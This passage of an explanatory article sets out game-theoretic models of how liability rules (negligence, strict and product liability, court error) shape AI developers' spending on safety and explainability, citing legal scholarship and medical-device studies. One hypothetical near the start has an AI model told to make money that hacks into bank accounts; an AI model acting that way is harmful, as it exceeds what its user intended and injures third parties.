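# Liability and AI developers' investment in safety and explainability: the game-theoretic models

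## Liability, safety effort and explainability: the basic model

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one causes to others. Since the early 1960s, economists and lawyers have studied how this duty changes the behaviour of people who might cause accidents, and they have later applied the same reasoning to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). They ask whether a developer that expects to pay damages, the money a court awards to a harmed person, will spend more on safety, and whether the threat of damages leads it to make its systems easier or harder to explain.

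Their main tool is game theory, the mathematical study of decisions in which one party's best choice depends on what the others do. The models leave out most of what makes a real lawsuit slow and unpredictable, but they can be used to work out exactly why a given rule would push a developer to take more care, and under what conditions it would fail to.

### What a harmed person has to prove

In a liability claim, one party asks a court to make another pay for its loss. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a user who tells an AI model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. A person whose account the model emptied could sue the developer, and in the United States she would normally have to show negligence. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, lists the four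 elements of a negligence claim, which vary little from state to state: duty, breach, causation and damages. Tort law, the law of wrongs outside contract, already puts everyone under a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property, though courts can disagree about whether a particular injury was foreseeable enough for the duty to cover it. The account holder would then have to show that the developer took less than reasonable care, that this caused her loss, and how large the loss was.

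Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm its system caused, however careful it was, so the harmed person needs to prove only the harm and the causal link. US law reserves pure strict liability for a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and van der Merwe and colleagues observe that courts are reluctant to add to the list.

Product liability falls somewhere in between. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A claimant has to prove a defect, the damage, and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The United Kingdom may follow. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A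 "Product"* (2026), the Law Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 on bringing software and AI systems under the UK's strict product liability regime.

Product liability is less strict than the term "strict liability" suggests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts how US doctrine has moved back towards negligence for complaints about a product's design or warnings. The claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the maker failed to warn adequately, and either comes close to proving carelessness. Liability remains truly strict for manufacturing defects, where one unit departs from its own design. Every copy of an AI model is the same, so most complaints about one will probably look like design complaints. Under the European directive, a manufacturer also avoids liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of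 scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Economists' results for strict liability are therefore a benchmark, because they assume a purer form of it than most AI developers would meet in court.

### The accident model

The standard model dates from the early 1970s. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, later extended it and surveyed it several times. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) starts with accidents that only the injurer can prevent, such as a plane falling on a house. In the AI version, the developer chooses its safety effort *x*, which is whatever it spends to make harm less likely, such as testing and safeguards. Harm of size *H* then occurs with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises, but by less with each further dollar. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) gives this curve a specific form for everyday failures such as toxic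 output or unqualified advice, with the accident rate falling as a power of the number of examples in the model's safety training. The paper does not cover catastrophic risks, for which nobody has a comparable curve.

Multiplying the probability by the harm gives the expected harm, *p*(*x*)*H*, which is what the harm would come to on average if the same situation arose many times. Society pays for the safety effort and also suffers the harm, so it wants the sum

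*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*

to be as small as possible. Shavell calls the effort that achieves this *x*\*. It usually leaves some risk in place, because past a certain point another dollar of precaution prevents less than a dollar of harm.

In a hypothetical example, a developer is about to release a system that, if it fails badly, will do $100 million of harm to people who never dealt with the company. The developer has three options. The careless one costs nothing and leaves a 4% risk of this harm, the careful one costs $1 million and leaves a 2% risk, and the extreme one costs $4 million and leaves a 1% risk.

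| Choice | Safety effort | Risk | Expected harm | Social cost | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | $0 | 4% | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Careful | $1 million | 2% | $2 million | $3 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| Extreme | $4 million | 1% | $1 million | $5 million | $5 million | $4 million |

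The careful choice has the lowest social cost, so it is efficient, even though the extreme choice would prevent more harm. Moving from careless to careful costs $1 million and reduces expected harm by $2 million. Moving from careful to extreme costs another $3 million but reduces expected harm by only $1 million more.

Without liability, the developer pays only for its safety effort, so it picks the careless option and third parties bear an expected loss of $4 million.

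Under strict liability, the developer pays for that loss. Its own costs become $4 million, $3 million and $5 million, the same as society's, so it chooses to be careful. This result does not depend on the particular numbers. A developer that always pays *H* when harm occurs minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*, so it chooses *x*\* whatever the shape of *p*(*x*).

Negligence leads the developer to the same choice. Suppose that courts set due care, the level of safety effort that the law requires, at the careful level. A careless developer is liable and expects to pay $4 million. A careful one spends $1 million and owes nothing, whether or not the harm happens. An extreme one also owes nothing but spends $4 million. The developer therefore chooses the careful level, and the reasoning is general. Effort beyond due care costs the developer more without reducing its liability. With effort below due care,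 the developer expects to pay *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*, which is at least *x*\* + *p*(*x*\*)*H* and therefore more than *x*\*. J. P. Brown proved both results in 1973.

Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, argues that courts set due care at roughly the efficient level. He cites the US judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1947 that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected loss. If each added precaution is compared with the expected loss it would prevent, Hand's test finds a developer negligent only when its care falls below the efficient level. Shavell argues that judges weigh risk against the burden of avoiding it based on their sense of fairness, and so behave roughly as if they did this calculation, though he does not claim that they actually do it.

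Even a careful developer's system has a one-in-fifty chance of causing $100 million in damage. The developer pays for that damage under strict liability, while the victims bear it under negligence. If the negligence rule worked perfectly, no court would ever rule against a developer, because every developer would meet the standard. Negligence also gives developers a larger reward for being careful. Strict liability makes the careful choice $1 million cheaper for the developer than the careless one, while negligence makes it $3 million cheaper because a developer that takes due care owes nothing.

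The two rules also require a court to establish different things. Under strict liability, the court must establish the harm and its cause. Under negligence, it must also determine how much safety effort the developer made and how much the developer should have made. Determining the second amount requires knowing the curve *p*(*x*). In the example, someone would have to persuade a judge that $1 million of testing cuts the risk from 4% to 2%. For a new kind of AI system, even the developer probably does not know this.

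Courts will not assess some parts of safety effort. In Shavell's example, a driver checks the rear-view mirror too seldom. No court can find out how often he looked, so no standard of due care includes it, and a negligence rule gives him no reason to look more often. Strict liability does, because he pays for the accident whether or not he was negligent. Weil expects a similar omission with AI. He thinks courts will ask whether the company applied well-established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build a system with those features at all, given how little anyone knows about controlling it. Weil advocates strict liability and helped design a Rhode Island bill to impose it, but his prediction fits how courts treat other activities.

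This analysis assumes a court that sees everything, a developer able to pay $100 million, and harmed people who recover their whole loss. But courts make mistakes about care, a start-up may not have $100 million, and the law doesn't compensate every loss. The European directive, for example, covers only natural persons and excludes damage to property that the owner uses exclusively for professional purposes. A developer that is liable for only part of *H* will weigh only that part when it chooses its safety effort.

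### How much to release

A developer chooses how much effort to put into safety, which economists call care, and how widely to release the system, which they call the activity level. For a driver, slowing down for curves is care, and the number of miles driven is activity. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, first separated the two. When a model includes activity, strict liability and negligence no longer give the same result.

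Suppose a developer can release its system in several countries. Each release needs its own $1 million of careful testing and carries its own 2% risk of $100 million in harm. The first country is worth $10 million to the developer, the second $5 million and the third $2 million. Under strict liability, each release costs the developer $3 million in testing and expected damages, so it stops after two countries. Under negligence, a careful developer pays only for testing. It would make a $1 million profit in the third country, so it releases there too, although that release costs society $3 million and brings in only $2 million. Negligence therefore leads to too many releases, even though each one is careful.

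The same thing happens through prices if the developer sells in a competitive market. Under strict liability the price includes the product's accident losses, so customers buy less. Under negligence the price leaves those losses out, and customers buy too much.

This flaw in negligence is more serious when more risk remains after due care. It hardly matters for lawn-mowing, but in the example the remaining expected harm is twice the cost of the safety effort, so the flaw is large. Courts could in principle fix it by treating excessive release as negligence, but they would need to know what each release was worth, and they generally do not try to find out. Weil compares this to the case of a driver who runs over a pedestrian, where the court asks whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, but never whether the trip was worth making. Strict liability has its own weakness when victims can also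 affect the risk, because someone who is sure of full compensation has less reason to limit their own exposure. Shavell proves that no rule based only on the parties' care and the harm done can lead everyone to choose the right levels of both care and activity.

### Equilibrium, principals and agents, signals

So far the developer has faced a fixed rule, and no one else's choices have mattered. Most models of AI liability involve at least two parties who respond to each other, and three ideas recur in them.

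In an equilibrium, no party would want to change its choice, given what the others are doing. The outcome need not be good. In one of Shavell's examples, injurers (say, drivers) and victims (cyclists) can both reduce the risk of a loss of 100. With no liability, drivers take no care. Cyclists spend 2 on care, because that lowers their expected loss from 15 to 12. Neither side would gain by changing course, so this is an equilibrium. Its total cost is 14, but if both took care, the total would be 11. When the parties move in sequence, economists find the equilibrium by reasoning backwards from the last move. Tsoy does this for an AI supply chain. A model provider chooses how much to spend on safety, the firms that will use the model bargain over the fee, each firm adds safety work of its own, and then the firms compete for customers. He finds that the provider may spend less on safety than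 would be best for the industry, because it recovers through fees only part of the value its safety work creates. In his main model, the firms bear the accident costs and the provider has no liability, so only market pressure leads the provider to invest in safety.

In a principal-agent model, one party (the principal) sets the terms for another (the agent) whose effort it cannot fully see. Shavell (2008), in a dictionary entry also called *Liability for Accidents*, gives the example of liability insurance. Suppose the developer is strictly liable, dislikes risk and wants cover for the whole $100 million. An insurer that could observe the developer's safety effort would charge $4 million, $2 million or $1 million depending on the effort chosen, and the developer would choose to be careful. An insurer that cannot observe effort has to charge the same premium whatever the developer does. A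 fully insured developer then gains nothing from effort and takes the careless option, and the insurer, foreseeing this, charges $4 million. The usual remedy is partial cover. If the developer has to bear 60% of any loss, being careless costs it an expected $2.4 million on top of the premium, while being careful costs $2.2 million, including the cost of the effort. The developer is therefore careful, which is the efficient choice in this example. Shavell notes that where effort can vary by small degrees, care still tends to fall somewhat short. Courts and legislators are in much the same position as the insurer, since they set the standard of care and the damages but see the developer's effort only in part.

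A signal is a costly action by which an informed party shows what others cannot observe. Shavell's 1980 article uses restaurants to show why signals might be needed. If diners know how likely food poisoning is at each restaurant, clean restaurants can charge more, and restaurants will be careful even without liability. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that cleans up its kitchen cannot raise its prices, so dirty restaurants stay dirty. A clean restaurant could try to prove itself, for instance by paying for surprise inspections and publishing the results. This works only if dirty restaurants don't find it worthwhile to do the same, since diners learn nothing from an action that every restaurant takes. A careful AI developer has the same problem if its customers cannot tell it from a careless one. The problem is worse for people who are not its customers, because they cannot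 respond to the risk by switching developers.

### What explainability adds

Explainability is the extent to which people can establish why a system produced a given output. Interpretability is narrower and covers methods for reading a model's internal workings. These methods are one way to explain an output. Others, such as logging what the system received and did or rerunning it with one detail of the input changed, don't require looking inside the model.

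Many AI systems are opaque. An ordinary program follows instructions that a person wrote and can read. A modern AI model gets its behaviour from training, a process that adjusts a vast number of numerical settings until the outputs are good enough, and nobody attaches a meaning to any single setting. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, describe the result as a "black box" and draw out two consequences for accident law. The probability of harm becomes harder to estimate, so a court applying a negligence rule has more trouble working out how much that probability falls as care increases. There may also be more accidents in which every party behaved properly. Systems can also be opaque because a developer keeps no logs or refuses to share them. Li and colleagues add that many parties contribute to a typical AI system, which makes it hard to identify whose contribution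 caused the harm.

Explainability can affect the accident model in two separate ways, and arguments about it go wrong when they run the two together.

Explainability can make safety effort cheaper, because an engineer who can see why a system fails can fix the fault directly instead of testing around it. Suppose that new interpretability tools cut the cost of the extreme choice from $4 million to $1.5 million and change nothing else. The social cost of that choice falls to $2.5 million, below the $3 million of the careful choice, so the extreme choice is now efficient. A strictly liable developer adopts the tools because its own total cost falls from $3 million to $2.5 million. Under negligence, if courts leave due care where it was, the developer keeps spending $1 million and ignores the tools. If courts raise due care to the new level, the developer complies, and its cost rises from $1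 million to $1.5 million. A developer that expects courts to raise the standard would therefore prefer that nobody invented the tools. Weil lists interpretability research among the investments that liability would encourage. The example supports him for strict liability, but it suggests the opposite for negligence, at least when a developer expects its discoveries to become the new standard.

Explainability can also supply evidence. The victim of the hacked bank account may never learn that an AI system was involved, or whose it was, and without that link her claim fails under either rule. Suppose that, because systems are opaque, only one harmed person in five can prove the claim and collect. The careless choice then costs the developer an expected $0.8 million under both rules. The careful choice costs $1.4 million under strict liability and $1 million under negligence, so the developer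 is careless under both. The technology and the price of safety are unchanged, but expected liability is now too low to make care worthwhile. Better records of what the system did would restore the incentive. They could also help a careful developer defend itself against a negligence claim.

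## When the court cannot see the developer's safety effort

A court examines a developer's safety effort only after something has gone wrong, and it must rely on documents, logs and testimony from experts the two sides have hired. Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem. Society, the principal, wants the developer to choose the efficient effort *x*\*. Only the developer, the agent, knows what it spent and how seriously it took the work. Society can't charge or reward the developer for its actual effort *x*, so it must base any payment on what a court can establish, such as whether harm occurred, how large it was, and perhaps some imperfect evidence about care.

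### Making the developer bear the whole loss

Under strict liability, the developer bears all of *H*, so it gains the full value of every accident it prevents and chooses *x*\* even though nobody observes its effort. A fixed rent works the same way for a landowner who cannot watch a tenant work. The tenant keeps the harvest and so gains the full value of every extra hour in the field.

In AXRP's podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil sees the main advantage of liability over regulation as that it works even if the government does not know which steps would make a system safe. He doubts that the leading developers know either. Liability leaves finding out to the companies, which employ most of the experts. He also wants strict liability to lead a developer that isn't confident in a system to wait, perhaps six months, until better interpretability tools exist,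 without an official having to order the delay.

The result holds only if the developer is solvent and risk-neutral. A risk-neutral party cares only about its average loss, so it treats a 2% chance of losing $100 million like a certain loss of $2 million. A developer that cannot pay, or that has insured itself, does not bear the whole loss.

The result also depends on harmed people collecting reliably. Suppose only 40% of harms end in payment. Under strict liability, the careful choice costs the developer $1 million plus 40% of $2 million, or $1.8 million. The careless choice costs 40% of $4 million, or $1.6 million, so the developer is careless. Under negligence, with a court that always judges care correctly, the careful choice costs only $1 million and the careless one still costs $1.6 million, so the developer is careful. The court's ability to see effort makes up for the missing claims.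 In this example, strict liability leads the developer to be careful only if more than half of all harms end in payment, while under negligence more than a quarter is enough. A legislature could fix strict liability by multiplying damages by 2.5, but it would have to know the 40% figure.

### When a noisy signal is worth using

Evidence about effort is never perfect. In 1979, the economist Bengt Holmström proved when imperfect evidence is still worth using. In his model, a principal already ties an agent's payment to the outcome and must decide whether to use a second piece of evidence. That evidence is worth using if, and only if, it carries some information about effort that the outcome does not.

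Let *f*(*h*, *y*; *x*) be the probability of seeing the outcome *h* and the extra evidence *y* when effort is *x*. If *f* is the product of one factor that depends only on *h* and *y* and another that depends only on *h* and *x*, then *y* depends on effort only through the outcome, and the principal gains nothing by using it. Otherwise, the best payment rule uses *y*, even if *y* is very noisy.

The insurer from the basic model shows why. Carelessness saves the developer $1 million and raises the risk of an accident from 2% to 4%, so the insurer must leave the developer with at least $50 million of any loss to keep it careful. Suppose the insurer can send an inspector after an accident. If the developer skipped its tests, he reports this 80% of the time. If it ran them, he wrongly reports that it skipped them 20% of the time. The insurer can then leave the developer with a loss only when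 an accident happens and the report is bad. The chance of this is 3.2% for a careless developer and 0.4% for a careful one, so a loss of about $36 million is enough to keep the developer careful. The inspector is well worth having even though he is often wrong, because the careful developer now has a 0.4% chance of losing $36 million instead of a 2% chance of losing $50 million.

If he tossed a coin instead, the probabilities would be 2% and 1%, and the developer would have to bear the full $100 million after every bad toss. Its average loss would be the same as with no inspector, but each loss would be larger, which is worse for a developer that dislikes risk.

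A negligence trial is an inspection of this kind. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that in cases about car design, courts already look at the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and the fatality rate of the product line. When someone sues an employer for careless hiring or supervision, they look at accident rates and training. He argues that judges don't need to open the "black box" of a model, just as they don't need to understand the neuroscience of a human employee's mistake. This evidence is a useful signal in Holmström's sense if careful and careless developers tend to leave different records. The amount of press coverage after an accident is not a useful signal if it depends only on how bad the accident was.

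Two things limit what Holmström's result implies for liability. First, if the developer is solvent and risk-neutral and always pays for the harm it causes, strict liability already leads it to *x*\*, and no signal can improve on that. Second, the result applies to payments adjusted for how reliable the evidence is, and ordinary negligence damages are not adjusted this way. The developer pays for the whole harm if the court finds against it and nothing if it doesn't, so a negligence rule can use an informative signal and still give a bad incentive.

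### Negligence when the court makes mistakes

Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that, once harm has occurred, a court finds a developer with safety effort *x* negligent. With a perfect court, *F* is 1 for any effort below due care and 0 from due care upwards. With a court that makes mistakes, it slopes down more gradually. The developer then minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*F*(*x*)*H*

In the running example, suppose that courts find careful developers negligent with probability *a* and careless ones with probability *b*. Being careful then costs the developer $(1 + 2*a*) million and being careless costs $4*b* million, so the developer is careful only if 4*b* exceeds 1 + 2*a*.

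| *a* (court finds a careful developer negligent) | *b* (court finds a careless developer negligent) | Cost of being careful | Cost of being careless | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1.0 million | $4.0 million | Careful |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | $1.2 million | $3.2 million | Careful |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | $1.6 million | $2.4 million | Careful |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | $1.6 million | $1.6 million | Indifferent |
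| 0.3 | 0.3 | $1.6 million | $1.2 million | Careless |
| 1 | 1 | $3.0 million | $4.0 million | Careful |

At *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.4, the court finds careless developers negligent more often than careful ones, but the incentive to be careful is still zero. In the last row, the court learns nothing about effort and holds every developer liable. This is strict liability, and it does give developers an incentive to be careful.

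Letting a careless developer off weakens the incentive to be careful twice as much as wrongly blaming a careful one, because the careless developer has twice as many accidents. Ramakrishnan wants courts to change how they handle cases where a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself. He would let the jury find the developer negligent without further proof of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it was careful. Either version would probably raise *b*, and it would raise *a* somewhat too. If *a* rose from 0.3 to, say, 0.5 and *b* from 0.4 to 0.7, the careful choice would cost $2 million and the careless one $2.8 million, so the developer would be careful again. But the careful developer would pay more often, so it would have less reason to release the system at all.

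So far, error has only weakened the incentive, but it can also make the incentive too strong when effort can vary in small steps. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, show this for any party that must choose its behaviour before it knows where a court will draw the line, such as a railway whose sparks may set fire to a farmer's field. They published the analysis as Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*. Their *x* measures risky conduct. With *x* as safety effort instead, their result is as follows.

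At the efficient level *x*\*, one more dollar of effort prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. The developer's own saving from that dollar has two parts:

*F*(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*)*p*(*x*\*)*H*

Here *F*′ is the rate at which *F* changes as effort rises. It is negative, so the second part adds to the saving. The first part, *F*(*x*\*), is less than 1 because the developer would have paid for only some of the harm it prevents. This effect alone leads to too little care. The second part arises because extra effort also makes the developer less likely to pay for the harm that still happens. This effect alone leads to too much care. The developer takes less care than *x*\* if the two parts add up to less than a dollar, and more if they add up to more than a dollar.

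Suppose the developer is taking the efficient level of care, expected harm is $2 million, and a court would find it negligent 30% of the time. Another $100,000 of testing would prevent $100,000 of expected harm, which saves the developer 30% of that, or $30,000. If the testing also lowers the chance of a negligence finding from 30% to 25%, the developer saves about another 5% of $2 million, or $100,000. The total saving of about $130,000 exceeds the cost of the testing, so the developer goes past the efficient level. If the chance falls only to 29%, the total saving is about $50,000, and the developer cuts back. Its incentive to take care therefore depends on how much an extra dollar of care changes the chance of a negligence finding, as well as on how often courts are wrong.

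The extra spending may do little for safety. Suppose that courts find careless developers negligent 90% of the time and careful ones 30% of the time. Suppose also that a developer can spend $1.5 million on a programme so thorough and well documented that no court would fault it, but which cuts the risk only from 2% to 1.9%. Ordinary care would cost the developer $1.6 million in testing and expected damages, so it buys the programme, although the extra $500,000 that society spends prevents only $100,000 of expected harm.

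All of this assumes that a negligent developer pays for the whole harm, including harm that due care would not have prevented. FindLaw's encyclopedia entry on legal error explains that the analysis depends on this assumption. Calfee and Craswell show that if a negligent developer pays only for the harm that due care would have prevented, uncertainty can lead to too little care but never too much. A developer just short of the standard then owes almost nothing, so it has no reason to exceed the standard as a precaution. In the running example, half of the careless developer's expected harm would have happened even with due care, so it would pay for only $2 million. With *b* = 0.4 it expects to pay $0.8 million and stays careless, even if the court never blames a careful developer by mistake. If it had to pay for the whole harm, it would expect to pay $1.6 million and would be careful. Calfee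 and Craswell say that courts sometimes charge for the whole harm when care could have changed only the odds of an accident, which is the usual situation with AI.

They also correct the standard advice that if only 30% of offenders pay, the law should multiply the penalty by one over 0.3, or about 3.3. This is right when a negligent party pays only for the harm its negligence added. When it pays for the whole harm, the multiplier must be smaller, because taking more care also lowers the developer's chance of being found negligent. In the example where $100,000 of testing lowers that chance only to 29%, damages should be double the harm. Where it lowers the chance to 25%, damages should be about 77% of the harm, and tripling them would make the overspending on safety much worse. Courts rarely know how steeply *F* falls, so it is hard to say whether raising damages against AI developers would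 help.

### Can negligence reach the decision to release?

Legal scholars disagree about which liability rule suits AI, and much of the argument concerns systems that nobody knows how to make safe. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil wants the law to treat frontier AI much like the abnormally dangerous activities that already carry strict liability. He describes these activities as uncommon and able to create large risks for others even when the people involved are careful. Under the test in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of US law that courts often follow, Weil thinks training frontier models is clearly not an activity of common usage, because it takes so much computing power. He sees the key issue as whether a highly significant risk remains after reasonable care.

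Weil bases his argument against negligence on that remaining risk. In a July 2026 manuscript quoted by Ramakrishnan, he says that some failures will come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". A claimant harmed by such a failure cannot name a precaution the developer neglected, so in his view the developer cannot be held liable for negligence.

In terms of the model, the curve *p*(*x*) is flat, so the risk of harm is the same whatever the developer spends on safety. Suppose that there is a 4% risk of $100 million in harm and that release would earn the developer $3 million. The expected harm of $4 million exceeds the developer's gain, so it should hold the system back. A strictly liable developer would do so. If Weil is right about negligence, a developer under that rule would release the system, because it has skipped no precaution and would pay nothing.

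Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a system can itself be negligent. One can describe the developer as releasing too much, which is a matter of activity, or as choosing carelessly what to release, which is a matter of care. He finds the second description more natural, and he argues that courts can review the decision even if it counts as activity. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk.

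Ramakrishnan accepts that courts rarely ask whether a driver's trip was worth the risk, because society tolerates the ordinary risks of driving. He thinks society would not similarly excuse a developer for releasing an AI system that might do serious harm because the harm was impossible to foresee. Under the standard California instruction, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, without separating how carefully someone acted from whether they should have acted at all. A company that told jurors it had no way to make its product safe might well face punitive damages, which are meant to punish, on top of compensation.

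He also looked for a case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. Instead, the developers said that they had taken reasonable precautions. For example, in its answer to the suit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, OpenAI said that the model had passed thorough testing, including tests on mental health.

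This is weak evidence on the point in dispute. The suits he cites mostly concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide or fed delusions, and known precautions existed in those cases. Weil is talking about failures for which there are no known precautions. The drug case is also an imperfect fit, because the court's rule depends on what the company knew or should have known, and Weil is worried about harms that nobody could have predicted. Ramakrishnan's best reply is that a developer can know that a substantial risk remains without knowing what form it will take.

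If he is right about doctrine, a perfect court would reach the same result as strict liability in the $3 million case, because it would compare the gain with the $4 million of expected harm and find the release negligent. But a real court would have to estimate a risk that the developer itself can't measure and weigh it against the value of the release. It would probably get extreme cases right, such as a trivial product with a serious chance of disaster. In close cases *F* would be very uncertain, and the two effects that Craswell and Calfee describe would apply to the decision to release just as they do to testing. A court is also unlikely to ask whether the developer in the basic model should have stopped before the third country, so Weil's criticism of negligence still seems correct on that question.

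Ramakrishnan's stronger objection to strict liability is that the developer doesn't capture all the good its system does. If the release in the third country is worth $2 million to the developer and another $2 million to people who pay nothing for it, society gains $4 million at a cost of $3 million, so the release is worthwhile. But a strictly liable developer weighs only its own $2 million against the full $3 million and doesn't release. Under negligence it does. His examples include a model that teaches coding so well that a novice uses the skill to steal from a crypto wallet, and a medical chatbot that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Making the developer pay in every such case would discourage it from offering the service, and the people who would have benefited have no way of paying it to continue. An economist might suggest combining strict liability for the harms with a subsidy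 for the benefits, but courts can impose only the liability. The better rule for release decisions therefore depends on whether the harm left after due care is larger than the benefits the developer can't charge for, which will differ from one use of AI to another.

Negligence has one more advantage that the accident model leaves out. A claimant who must prove carelessness has a reason to investigate what the company did, and the findings can hurt its reputation. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that companies fear reputational harm more than damages. Several of the complaints against OpenAI allege that it squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a model before Google did. A claimant who did not have to prove carelessness would have less reason to investigate, though still some, because evidence of bad conduct raises awards.

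### What medical firms did when liability changed

None of these models gives a figure for how strongly a real company responds to liability. The closest evidence comes from medical devices, largely from work by Alberto Galasso of the University of Toronto and Hong Luo of Harvard Business School. *Punishing Robots* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) starts with a simple model of a firm that may replace its current product with a new one. The firm weighs the difference in profit against the change in expected liability costs, so higher liability discourages riskier new products and encourages safer ones. A firm that expects to pay $100 million per accident would not launch a product that earned $1 million more but raised the risk from 2% to 4%. It would launch one that earned $500,000 less but lowered the risk to 1%. So nobody can tell from theory alone whether liability will reduce innovation overall.

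Their best-known study uses a natural experiment that began with Vitek, the leading US maker of jaw implants in the 1980s. Its implants failed, and it filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after many patients sued. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the polymer and still had money. DuPont won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million, while its revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars. Silicone suppliers were also facing suits over breast implants, and many suppliers stopped selling to makers of any kind of permanent implant.

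Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, used US patents on medical devices with application dates between 1985 and 1995. They compared implant technologies with other medical devices before and after 1990, excluding jaw and breast implants to measure the effect on firms whose own products had not failed. After 1990 implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. The two groups had followed similar trends until then, and the gap widened as more polymer suppliers left the market. US firms' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. Implant approvals by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, also fell relative to approvals of other devices. The polymer suppliers, including DuPont, did not reduce their own patenting. In 1998 Congress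 exempted suppliers that take no part in designing or making the implants from liability, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. The 36% figure comes from the 2019 draft, and Galasso and Luo (2022) draw the same conclusion in the published article.

This was mostly a change in activity rather than care, since the suppliers left the market instead of making a safer polymer. DuPont won in court every time, so legal defense costs rather than damages were the cause. In the running example, suppose that each accident costs the developer $20 million in legal fees whoever wins. That adds $0.4 million to the expected cost of the careful choice and $0.8 million to that of the careless one. With the court at 0.3 and 0.4, where the incentive was zero, the careful choice would now cost $2 million and the careless one $2.4 million, so the fees would make the developer careful.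 But they also raise the cost of being in the market at all, so a company that earns little there may leave.

A later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo 2024, since published in a journal as Galasso and Luo 2026), looks at suits against the makers themselves. It followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020, using FDA applications to count new products and federal records to identify large groups of lawsuits. While a firm was a defendant, about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to market a new product in the category under litigation. Other firms in the category also cut back, but by less. Neighbouring categories showed no effect, patenting did not slow, and applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. Because firms that expect lawsuits may differ in other ways from firms that do not, Galasso and Luo also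 used events that changed the chance of a suit for unrelated reasons, such as a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that shielded devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review from claims under state law. These tests gave results in the same direction.

The 2024 study also found that devices firms introduced during and after litigation were safer than those introduced before it, judged by how many of the reported problems involved death or injury. The text of the firms' patents suggests that litigation also moved their research towards safety. These results are close to what the accident model predicts, although a safer product is only indirect evidence of greater effort.

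Other evidence suggests that lower liability can reduce innovation. *Punishing Robots*, by Galasso and Luo, reports their earlier finding that patenting of medical devices fell by 15% when US states capped damages for pain and suffering. The caps reduced what doctors might have to pay in lawsuits, so doctors had less need for devices that help prevent mistakes. The paper also describes a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore of large US manufacturers in the early 1980s. Firms with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research, except where those costs were very high. This correlation may partly arise because some industries have both high risks and large research budgets.

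The developer of a general-purpose AI model sells the same input to many industries, as DuPont did, and often knows little about what its customers build with it. Galasso and Luo say that large suppliers may withdraw from the riskiest uses when harm is hard to predict and the firms they supply are small enough to go bankrupt, and they name AI and robotics as likely settings. But DuPont earned almost no revenue from implants, so it lost little by leaving. An AI developer may earn a good deal from a risky use, and it would probably restrict some functions, such as medical advice, before it gave up a whole industry.

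Medical devices also have a regulator that collects reports of deaths and injuries and publishes most of them. The 2024 study found that firms were more likely to be sued when these reports were public. AI has no comparable public record of harm, so the same legal rule may lead to fewer suits against AI developers and a smaller response from them. All of these studies measure what happens when the threat of liability rises or falls. None compares strict liability with negligence, so they can't settle the argument between Weil and Ramakrishnan.

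## When explainability gives evidence to the other side

The logs, test reports and interpretability tools that help a developer's engineers find a fault can also help a claimant's expert prove it in court. A developer's choice of how explainable to make its system therefore affects how easily it can find faults and how easily others can prove them.

If the second effect is larger, the developer may obfuscate, which means making a system less explainable than it would be if no one were checking it. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, worked out when a firm would do this. They believe they were the first to model explainability as a strategic choice. *From Black Box to Glass Box* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2025), the version later published in a journal, reaches the same main conclusions. Their model has a government inspector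 who audits and fines firms, but no victims, courts or damages.

### The audit game

A firm runs an algorithm that brings in a fixed revenue but may misbehave without anyone intending it, as when competing pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high. Misconduct costs society *K*. The letters *x* and *p* now mean something different from what they meant in the accident model: *x* is explainability, and *p* is the probability of compliance, meaning the chance that no misconduct occurs. The firm chooses both to minimise

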